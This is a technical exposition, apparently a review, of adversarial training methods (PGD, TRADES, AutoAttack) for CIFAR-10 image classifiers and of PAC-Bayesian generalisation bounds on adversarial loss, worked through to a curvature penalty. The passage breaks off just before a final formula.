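# PAC-Bayesian bounds on adversarial loss as training objectives: theory and evidence on robust generalisation

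## Adversarial training, TRADES and the robust generalisation gap

A PAC-Bayesian bound on adversarial loss is an upper limit, valid with high probability, on a classifier's expected loss on new inputs that an attacker has altered. The limit is the classifier's loss on altered training inputs plus a term that grows with how much the learned weights depend on the training data. Several research groups have added penalties derived from such bounds to standard methods for training attack-resistant image classifiers. They did so because networks that learn to withstand attacks on their training images withstand the same attacks much less often on new images.

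These attacks exploit a known weakness of neural networks. A change to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still change the label the network assigns. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

### What the attacker may change

The running example is CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change in the list, and the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Software rescales colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so this limit lets the attacker change every colour value at once by up to 8 of the original levels, in any pattern. Some studies instead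 limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

Take a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, for instance cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The adversarial loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Its average over the $m$ training examples is

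$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

$R(\theta)$, without the hat, is the same average over the whole data distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it from test images. Robust accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under a specified attack and $\varepsilon$. The theory is mostly about losses, while the experimental results are mostly accuracies, and the two need not change in proportion.

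### PGD and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed robust training as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$. A small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted attack fools the network, because even the worst perturbation causes little loss. That maximum is hard to find because no formula gives it and the loss as a function of $\delta$ can have many separate peaks.

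Their tool was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The program first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed. The sign of each of the gradient's 3,072 entries shows whether raising that colour value would raise or lower the loss. The program keeps only these signs and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. It can ignore the sizes of the entries because the $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value by the full step doesn't restrict the others. Finally, the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit.

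If a colour value starts at 100, each step is 2 levels and the gradient stays positive, the first four steps give 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would reach 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

PGD adversarial training (AT) runs this attack on each batch of training images against the current network and then updates the weights by gradient descent on the perturbed images. Its objective is the adversarial loss with cross-entropy (CE) as $\ell$:

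$$\hat R_{\mathrm{AT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels within a radius of 8, from a random starting point. Danskin's theorem shows that a weight update computed at one perturbed image lowers the maximum loss over all perturbations if the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation is an exact maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, and they defend the procedure on the grounds that the adversarial training loss fell steadily.

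### TRADES

AT fits the network only to perturbed images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) made this trade-off explicit by writing robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so that a permitted perturbation can push them across.

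Gradient methods cannot minimise counts of errors, so TRADES puts a smooth substitute in place of each part:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{T}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda_t \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(s_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,s_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image departs from the prediction on the clean one. PAC-Bayesian bounds use the same divergence to compare distributions over weights. The second term does not use the label, so it rewards the network for giving the same answer throughout the permitted region, whether or not that answer is right. PGD again approximates the maximum, starting slightly away from the clean image because the divergence has zero gradient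 there.

The weight $\lambda_t$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) controls how heavily TRADES penalises predictions that change under attack. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As $\lambda_t$ grows without limit, the best solution tends towards a constant prediction, which no attack can change but which is useless. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The true label alternates along a line in intervals of length $\varepsilon$, so a classifier that labels every clean point correctly fails on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both.

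Real data are kinder, though the exchange rate worsens. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon = 0.031$, just under 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack:

| $\lambda_t$ | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 81.7% |

The first tenfold increase raises robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. The next fivefold increase raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. A comparison between training methods therefore needs both accuracies, because a method can gain robustness just by trading away clean accuracy in this way.

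### Why measured robustness depends on the attack

PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the loss it finds is close to the maximum. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients.

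Measured robust accuracy can only overstate the true figure, because a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, while a failed one may have missed it. A single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM), 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

PGD can also fail much more badly than this. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions, so the network looks more robust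 under PGD although its actual robustness is unchanged.

Their remedy, AutoAttack (AA), combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss that does not react to the scale of the scores;
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

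AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Across 49 published models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. One defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against the first attack alone and 0% against all four.

AT and TRADES lost comparatively little accuracy. The AT model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Still, these three-point drops are a reason to distrust small gains measured under PGD alone, because a penalty that changes the shape of the loss or the scale of the scores might raise accuracy by a point or two merely by making PGD less effective. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench,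 a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### The gap, and two things it is not

The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, measured under the same attack. In a hypothetical example, a network under 10-step PGD correctly labels 40,000 of 50,000 training images and 5,000 of 10,000 test images, so its robust accuracies are 80% and 50% and the gap is 30 percentage points. If the training images were attacked with PGD and the test images with AutoAttack, the result would also reflect the difference between the two attacks.

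Theoretical work usually defines the gap as a difference in losses, $R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)$ or a variant of it. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, subtracts a stricter training loss that also penalises correct predictions with too small a margin.

Robust overfitting occurs when test robustness falls late in training while training robustness keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, after robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end of training. The robust generalisation gap is instead the difference between robust accuracy on the training and test sets, and it can grow without robust overfitting. Suppose that, between the middle and end of training, a network's robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on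 training images and falls from 54% to 50% on test images. The gap grows by 24 points, from 6 to 30, of which 20 come from higher training accuracy and 4 from robust overfitting. If test accuracy had stayed at 54%, there would have been no robust overfitting, but the gap would still have reached 26 points.

The literature does not always distinguish robust overfitting from the robust generalisation gap. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms almost interchangeably, whereas *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats them as related but distinct. The distinction matters for judging a remedy. Early stopping, for instance, avoids the late fall in test robustness but leaves whatever gap existed at the stopping point. A small gap also means little by itself, because a network that guesses at random among ten classes has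 10% robust accuracy on both the training and test sets, and therefore a gap of zero.

A network can also overfit to one weak attack. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ produced networks with no robustness to PGD, because the one-step attack generates such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn only those. Testing on the training images with a stronger attack reveals this failure. Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting, by contrast, cannot be detected on the training images, because the network keeps improving on them. It appears only on held-out images, under the same attack used in training.

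How large the gap must be is an open theoretical question. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result for data from a simple Gaussian model in $d$ dimensions, where robust generalisation needs more examples than ordinary generalisation by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), which assumes nothing about the data distribution, finds that robustness does not increase the worst-case number of examples needed. The results are compatible because two tasks can have the same guarantee for the hardest distribution and still differ on an easier one. The second result also applies to a procedure that combines many robustly trained models, each fitted to a different subsample, so it does not guarantee the performance of a single network trained with one run of AT.

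### What a bound offers, and why one might train on it

A generalisation bound links the loss that one can measure to the loss that one cares about. In outline:

$$\text{test adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{training adversarial loss} + \text{complexity charge},$$

with probability at least $1-\tau$ over the draw of the $m$ training examples. With $\tau = 0.05$, at most one training set in twenty would make the inequality fail. In the PAC-Bayesian form the two losses are averages over randomly drawn weights, and the charge grows with the distance between the learned distribution of weights and one fixed before training. The inequality holds for all learned distributions at once, which is what entitles anyone to search for the one with the smallest right-hand side.

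Adversarial training (AT) reduces only the first term on the right of the bound, the training loss. Suppose one set of weights has a training loss of 0.5 and a complexity term of 1.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.6. AT would select the first, while minimising the bound would select the second, because its bound is 1.3 rather than 1.7. The first might still have a lower test loss, since the bound is only an upper limit on that loss. A vacuous bound, such as a limit above 100% on an error rate, guarantees nothing. The case for minimising it then depends on whether doing so also lowers the test loss, which only experiments can show.

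The inequality requires the true inner maximum on the training set, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it, so a right-hand side computed with PGD may be too low to bound the true adversarial loss. One can instead bound the loss under a fixed PGD attack, but the guarantee then covers only that attack.

The penalties derived from this theory are added to AT or TRADES. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, each training step runs PGD, computes the AT or TRADES loss, and then adds penalties on the curvature of that loss (trace-of-Hessian regularisation, TrH) and on the size of the weights. Second-order statistics optimisation, which *S2O* (2026) presents as an enhancement of adversarial training, adds a penalty on correlations between weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) computes the AT or TRADES loss after slightly perturbing the weights to increase it, which amounts to adding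 that increase to the original loss as a penalty. The fair baseline for each method is therefore AT or TRADES without the penalty, run with the same network, data and stopping rule.

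## The PAC-Bayesian bound applied to adversarial loss

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that for most random training sets, the training loss approximates the test loss well. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayesian bounds in the late 1990s, and Olivier Catoni later proved the linear form behind trace-of-Hessian regularisation. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a short proof of the linear form for any loss between 0 and a constant $C$.

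### Prior, posterior and the randomised classifier

The bound applies to a distribution over networks rather than a single network. Before seeing the training data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution $P$ over the weights $\theta$. Training then produces a posterior distribution $Q$ over the same weights, which may depend on the data in any way and need not follow from $P$ by Bayes' rule.

To label an image, the randomised classifier (or Gibbs classifier) draws weights from $Q$ and returns the answer of the resulting network. Its expected adversarial loss on new data is $\mathbb{E}_Q R$, the average of $R(\theta)$ over draws from $Q$, and its adversarial loss on the training set is $\mathbb{E}_Q \hat R$. The distance between the two distributions is

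$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right],$$

with densities in place of probabilities when the weights are continuous.

Suppose $P$ gives equal probability to eight networks and $Q$ gives equal probability to two of them. The ratio $Q/P$ is 4 for both, so the divergence is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, and if $Q$ equals $P$, it is zero. The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a network that has zero probability under $P$. When the weights are continuous, the bound needs them to be random, because a continuous prior gives every exact list of weights probability zero and a $Q$ concentrated on one list would have infinite divergence.

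### Why the adversarial loss fits without changes

Fix the weights and take one example. Its adversarial loss is a single number that depends on no other example. The search over perturbations may be hard, but it happens entirely inside that example. So $m$ independent examples give $m$ independent numbers, whose average is $\hat R(\theta)$ and whose expectation is $R(\theta)$. If $\ell$ lies in $[0, C]$, so does its maximum. The proof uses nothing else about the loss. Wang and colleagues accordingly put the adversarial loss straight into the standard theorem, as do Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*

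The TRADES loss also gives one number per example, so the same theorem applies to a bounded version of it. The theorem then bounds the TRADES loss on new data, which is different from the adversarial loss.

Counting several perturbed copies of an image as separate examples would violate the independence assumption. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot et al., 2021) averages over sampled perturbations instead of taking the maximum, so it needs a different inequality that allows for dependent data.

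The theorem's penalty does not contain $\varepsilon$, so for given $P$ and $Q$ it is the same with no attacker ($\varepsilon = 0$) as with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect a larger generalisation gap under attack. It could account for a larger gap only if fitting attacked images forces $Q$ further from $P$, which depends on training.

### How the proof works

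Write $\Delta(\theta) = R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)$ for the gap of a single network, and fix a number $\beta > 0$. Hoeffding's lemma limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expectation. For any fixed $\theta$ it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{\beta\Delta(\theta)} \le e^{\beta^2C^2/(8m)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over possible training sets of $m$ examples. The exponential gives most weight to the unlucky training sets on which the gap is large.

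This holds for every $\theta$, so it also holds on average over $P$. Because $P$ is the same for all training sets, one may average over weights first and training sets second:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\, e^{\beta\Delta(\theta)} \le e^{\beta^2C^2/(8m)}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\tau$ times its mean with probability at most $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\tau$, then, the training set satisfies

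$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\, e^{\beta\Delta(\theta)} \le \frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{\beta^2C^2/(8m)}.$$

So far $Q$ has not appeared. A change of measure, which Alquier credits in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan, turns the average over $P$ into one over $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\, e^{\beta\Delta(\theta)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\, e^{\beta\Delta(\theta)-\ln (Q(\theta)/P(\theta))} \;\ge\; e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q\Delta-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

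The first inequality reweights each network by $P/Q$, and the second holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Combining this with the previous line, taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives the linear form:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta} + \frac{\beta C^2}{8m} + \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\beta}.$$

The step that uses Markov's inequality is the only one that can fail on an unlucky training sample, and it comes before $Q$ is introduced, so the bound holds for every $Q$ simultaneously.

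### The square-root form and the linear form

McAllester's bound for error rates, as Alquier states it, has no $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\tau)+\tfrac52\ln m+8}{2m-1}}.$$

The two forms are close relatives. For a given $Q$, the linear penalty is smallest at

$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{C}\sqrt{8m\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\tau)\big)},$$

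where it equals $C\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\tau))/(2m)}$. For $C = 1$ this is almost exactly McAllester's penalty without the small extra terms.

They differ much more as objectives for training. Adversarial weight perturbation and S2O both start from a square-root bound, and Wang and colleagues argue that the square root makes direct minimisation over $Q$ difficult. In the linear form only two terms depend on $Q$, namely $\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\beta$. The first is linear in $Q$ and the second is convex, so there is a single minimum, and the change of measure supplies it exactly:

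$$Q^*(\theta) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,e^{-\beta\hat R(\theta)}.$$

This is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior $P$ towards networks with low adversarial training loss, more sharply for larger $\beta$. If two networks are equally likely under $P$ and their losses differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss is 2.7 times as likely under $Q^*$ at $\beta = 100$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 1{,}000$.

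*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) shows that with ordinary cross-entropy and $\beta = m$, the Gibbs posterior is exactly the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the training labels. With adversarial cross-entropy, a product over the training images replaces the likelihood. Each factor is the lowest probability that the network gives to the correct label anywhere in that image's permitted region.

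The square-root form has no such closed solution. Its penalty rises more slowly as the divergence grows. With 50,000 examples, one more unit of divergence adds about 1/45,000 to the penalty when the divergence is 5,000, and about 1/141,000 when it is 50,000. The sum of training loss and penalty also need not be convex in $Q$. Alquier suggests avoiding this with the inequality $\sqrt{ab}\le a\lambda/2+b/(2\lambda)$, which brings back a free parameter and, in effect, the linear form.

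Even the Gibbs posterior is too complicated to handle exactly for a network with millions of weights, so Wang and colleagues restrict $Q$ to Gaussian distributions. This restriction turns the linear form into a penalty on curvature.

### What the bound is worth on 50,000 images

CIFAR-10 has $m = 50{,}000$ training images. Take the adversarial error as the loss, so that $C = 1$, and let $\tau = 0.05$. The total penalty, meaning everything on the right-hand side except the training error, is then:

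| Penalty | KL = 5,000 | KL = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear form, best $\beta$ | 0.224 ($\beta \approx 44{,}700$) | 0.707 ($\beta \approx 141{,}400$) |
| Linear form, $\beta = m$ | 0.225 | 1.125 |
| Linear form, $\beta = \sqrt m \approx 224$ | 22.4 | 224 |
| Square-root form | 0.224 | 0.707 |

If a randomised classifier has 50% robust error on the training images and the divergence is 5,000, the bound guarantees at most 72% robust error on new images, which is weak but informative. If the divergence is 50,000, the bound is 121%, which is vacuous. With 20% robust training error, the two bounds are 42% and 91%, and the second is slightly worse than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes.

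Tighter forms exist, but they don't change the bound's value much, and the size of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ matters most. Seeger's bound, as improved by Maurer, limits the divergence between the two error rates rather than their difference. For the classifier with 20% training error, it gives about 41% and 84%.

Alquier illustrates the scale of these divergences with a small network of 1,000,100 weights, each either $-1$ or $+1$, and a prior that treats all settings as equally likely. Each weight that training fixes adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the divergence, so singling out one network gives a divergence of about 693,000. With 50,000 training images the penalty would be 2.6, far above any possible error rate. A divergence of 5,000 corresponds to fixing only about 7,200 such weights. To keep the divergence that low for a network with millions of weights, training must leave most of them nearly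 as uncertain as the prior did, or the prior must already be close to a good solution.

### Choosing β

The best $\beta$ depends on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, and therefore on the data, but the proof requires $\beta$ to be fixed before the data are seen. The usual solution is to list candidate values in advance, divide the permitted failure probability among them with a union bound, and use whichever value gives the smallest bound. With $K$ candidates, $\ln(1/\tau)$ becomes $\ln(K/\tau)$. For the list $1, 2, \dots, m$, one of the grids that Alquier considers, this adds $\ln m = \ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ to the divergence. At a divergence of 5,000, the penalty rises from 0.2237 to 0.2239.

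Wang and colleagues call $\beta\propto m$ a common choice, while Xu and Zhang say that $\beta$ is usually of order $\sqrt m$. Germain and colleagues compare the two. At $\beta = m$, the term $\beta C^2/(8m)$ equals $C^2/8$ for any number of examples $m$, so when $C = 1$ the bound always exceeds the training error by at least 12.5 percentage points. (Germain and colleagues use a looser constant in Hoeffding's lemma, which makes this term $C^2/2$.) At $\beta = \sqrt m$, every term of the penalty shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

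That argument holds the divergence fixed and lets $m$ go to infinity, but CIFAR-10 is far from that limit. As the table shows, $\beta = \sqrt m$ is far too small there. When the divergence is 5,000, the best value is about $200\sqrt m$, which for CIFAR-10 is close to $m$. With a million examples and the same divergence, $\beta = m$ would give a penalty of 0.130 and the best $\beta$ a penalty of 0.050, so the floor would matter. If the divergence grew in proportion to $m$, so would the best $\beta$, and no choice of $\beta$ would make the penalty vanish.

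None of this affects which $Q$ is best for a given $\beta$, since $\beta C^2/(8m)$ does not depend on $Q$. A researcher who only wants a training objective can ignore the floor and tune $\beta$ as a hyperparameter, but the floor matters to someone who wants to quote the right-hand side as a guarantee.

### Where neural-network training departs from the conditions

**Bounded loss.** Cross-entropy goes to infinity as the probability of the correct class goes to zero, and an attacker tries to push that probability down. Clipping the loss at some $C$ is one remedy, but the penalty at the best $\beta$ is proportional to $C$, so it rises from 0.224 at $C=1$ to 2.24 at $C=10$. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, so a guarantee is only useful if it is below that value, and the penalty alone nearly reaches it.

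Another remedy is to bound the error rate and use cross-entropy only as a surrogate during training. Alquier describes how Dziugaite and Roy did this for ordinary classification. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is therefore never smaller than the error, even when an attacker chooses the image. The bound on robust error, with $C = 1$, stays valid when this scaled cross-entropy replaces the training error, and it needs no clipping. It becomes vacuous once the average adversarial cross-entropy on the training set reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

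An assumption about the loss's tails can also replace boundedness. The proof uses boundedness and independence only through Hoeffding's lemma, so any assumption that gives a similar exponential bound is enough. Germain and colleagues derive versions for sub-Gaussian losses, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, and for sub-gamma losses, whose tails are somewhat heavier. Xu and Zhang state their theorem for bounded losses but point to conditions of this kind for cross-entropy. However, these assumptions concern adversarial losses on an unknown distribution, so no finite sample can confirm them.

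The prior $P$ must not depend on the training set, because the proof swaps the order of averaging over weights and training sets. $P$ can be centred at the random weights from which training starts. Its variance can also be chosen from a list fixed in advance, though this requires another union bound. Centring $P$ at weights already trained on the same images would make the divergence look small, but the theorem would no longer apply.

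The prior can be centred on a pretrained network if that network was trained on data separate from those used to compute the bound. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) treat fine-tuning this way in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. One can also split the training set, build the prior on one part and compute the bound on the rest. An even split leaves $m = 25{,}000$ examples for the bound, so splitting helps only if the better prior reduces a divergence of 5,000 to below 2,500.

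**Random draws, not the deployed network.** The theorem limits the average loss of networks drawn from $Q$. Practitioners usually deploy one fixed network, such as the mean of $Q$, and nothing in the proof prevents the mean from doing worse than a typical draw. Several related guarantees come closer to practice:

- For a network drawn once from $Q$ and then kept, Alquier proves a version with $\ln(Q(\theta)/P(\theta))$ at the drawn weights in place of the divergence. It can fail through an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky training set.
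- For a classifier that averages the class probabilities of many draws, the original bound carries over if the loss is convex in those probabilities. Unclipped cross-entropy is convex, but clipping destroys this property.
- For a majority vote, the error is at most twice that of the randomised classifier, because a wrong vote requires at least half of the draws to be wrong. The limit of 42% above becomes 85%.

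Extending the bound to the network at the mean of $Q$ requires a further argument about how much a network's outputs change when its weights change. Bounds for deterministic networks are based on this argument. The theorem already covers an attacker who knows every draw, because $\mathbb{E}_Q R$ uses the worst perturbation for each drawn network separately. It therefore also covers an attacker who must choose the perturbation before the draw, since that attacker can do no more damage.

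The theorem also holds for the loss under a fixed PGD procedure, because the procedure produces one loss value per example, but the bound then covers only that attack, not the exact maximum of the loss. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) regard such a bound as a limited guarantee.

Writing $\hat R_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ for the training loss under PGD, a bound on the true adversarial loss needs one more term:

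$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\hat R-\hat R_{\mathrm{PGD}}\big] + \text{penalty}.$$

The term in brackets is how far PGD falls short of the maximum on the training images, and it is usually unknown. If PGD fools the drawn networks on 20% of the images while some permitted perturbation would fool them on 24%, a right-hand side computed with PGD is four percentage points too low. The attack also has to run separately against each network drawn from $Q$, because each has its own worst perturbation. Reusing perturbations computed against the mean weights will usually understate the loss further.

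## From the bound to a penalty on curvature

Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues approximately minimises the part of the linear bound that depends on $Q$, $\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\beta$, over Gaussian distributions. The proof replaces the expected adversarial loss with a second-order approximation and solves for the best variances algebraically. This leaves a single weight vector to optimise. The objective is the adversarial training loss plus penalties on the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss.

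Curvature here means the second derivatives of the loss $\hat R$ with respect to the weights. For a single weight $\theta_n$, $h_n = \partial^2\hat R/\partial\theta_n^2$ measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes and the others stay fixed. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains all the second derivatives, including those that involve two different weights. The $h_n$ form its diagonal, and their sum is its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$.

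### The divergence between two Gaussians

Let the network have $N$ weights. Under the prior $P = \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_0^2 I)$, the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Under the posterior $Q$, they are also independent, but each has its own mean $\theta_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. From this point, $\theta$ denotes the vector of means, and a network drawn from $Q$ has weights $\theta + \xi$, where $\xi_n$ is noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$.

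For a single weight with value $w$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = \frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_n^2} - \frac{(w-\theta_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} + \frac{w^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

Averaging over $Q$ turns $(w-\theta_n)^2$ into $\sigma_n^2$ and $w^2$ into $\theta_n^2+\sigma_n^2$. Adding up all the weights gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \frac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right].$$

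The term with $\|\theta\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared means, penalises moving the centre of $Q$ away from zero. Each bracket penalises changing one weight's variance, and it is zero only when $\sigma_n^2 = \sigma_0^2$. Moving a mean from 0 to $\sigma_0$ adds 0.5 to the divergence. Halving a variance adds about 0.10, and cutting it to a tenth adds about 0.70.

### The expected loss of a noisy network

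The bound also contains the average adversarial training loss over draws from $Q$. A Taylor expansion around the mean weights gives

$$\hat R(\theta+\xi) = \hat R(\theta) + \sum_n \xi_n\frac{\partial\hat R}{\partial\theta_n} + \frac12\sum_{n,k}\xi_n\xi_k H_{nk} + \dots$$

The linear terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic sum, $\xi_n\xi_k$ averages to zero for two different weights and to $\sigma_n^2$ when $n=k$, so only the diagonal of the Hessian survives. The cubic terms also vanish, since Gaussian noise is symmetric. The result is

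$$\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R \approx \hat R(\theta) + \frac12\sum_n\sigma_n^2 h_n,$$

with an error of fourth order in the standard deviations. Noise of variance 0.001 on a weight with curvature 10 raises the expected loss by 0.005. The same noise on a weight with curvature 0.1 raises it by 0.00005. This is how flatness enters the bound: the randomised classifier has a low training loss only if random changes to its weights do little damage.

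### The best variance for each weight

Each variance now affects the bound in two ways. A smaller $\sigma_n^2$ reduces the damage done by noise but takes $Q$ further from $P$. The terms that involve $\sigma_n^2$ are

$$\frac12\sigma_n^2h_n + \frac{1}{2\beta}\left[\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right],$$

and setting their derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma_n^{*2} = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+\beta\sigma_0^2h_n}.$$

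A weight with no curvature keeps its prior variance, and higher curvature narrows the distribution. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.001$, a curvature of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.00091 and a curvature of 10 gives 0.000091. The Laplace approximation is a close counterpart in Bayesian statistics and fits a Gaussian to the posterior around its peak. *Information-Theoretic Perspectives on Optimizers* (2025) derives this approximation with covariance $(H + I/\sigma^2)^{-1}$, which has the same form but uses the whole Hessian rather than its diagonal.

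Putting $\sigma_n^{*2}$ back into the expression cancels everything except a logarithm. The smallest value over all variances is therefore

$$\hat R(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_n\ln\big(1+\beta\sigma_0^2h_n\big).$$

In the last step, Wang and colleagues replace $\ln(1+x)$ by $x$. The $\beta$ in front of the sum cancels, and the objective of Theorem 3 appears:

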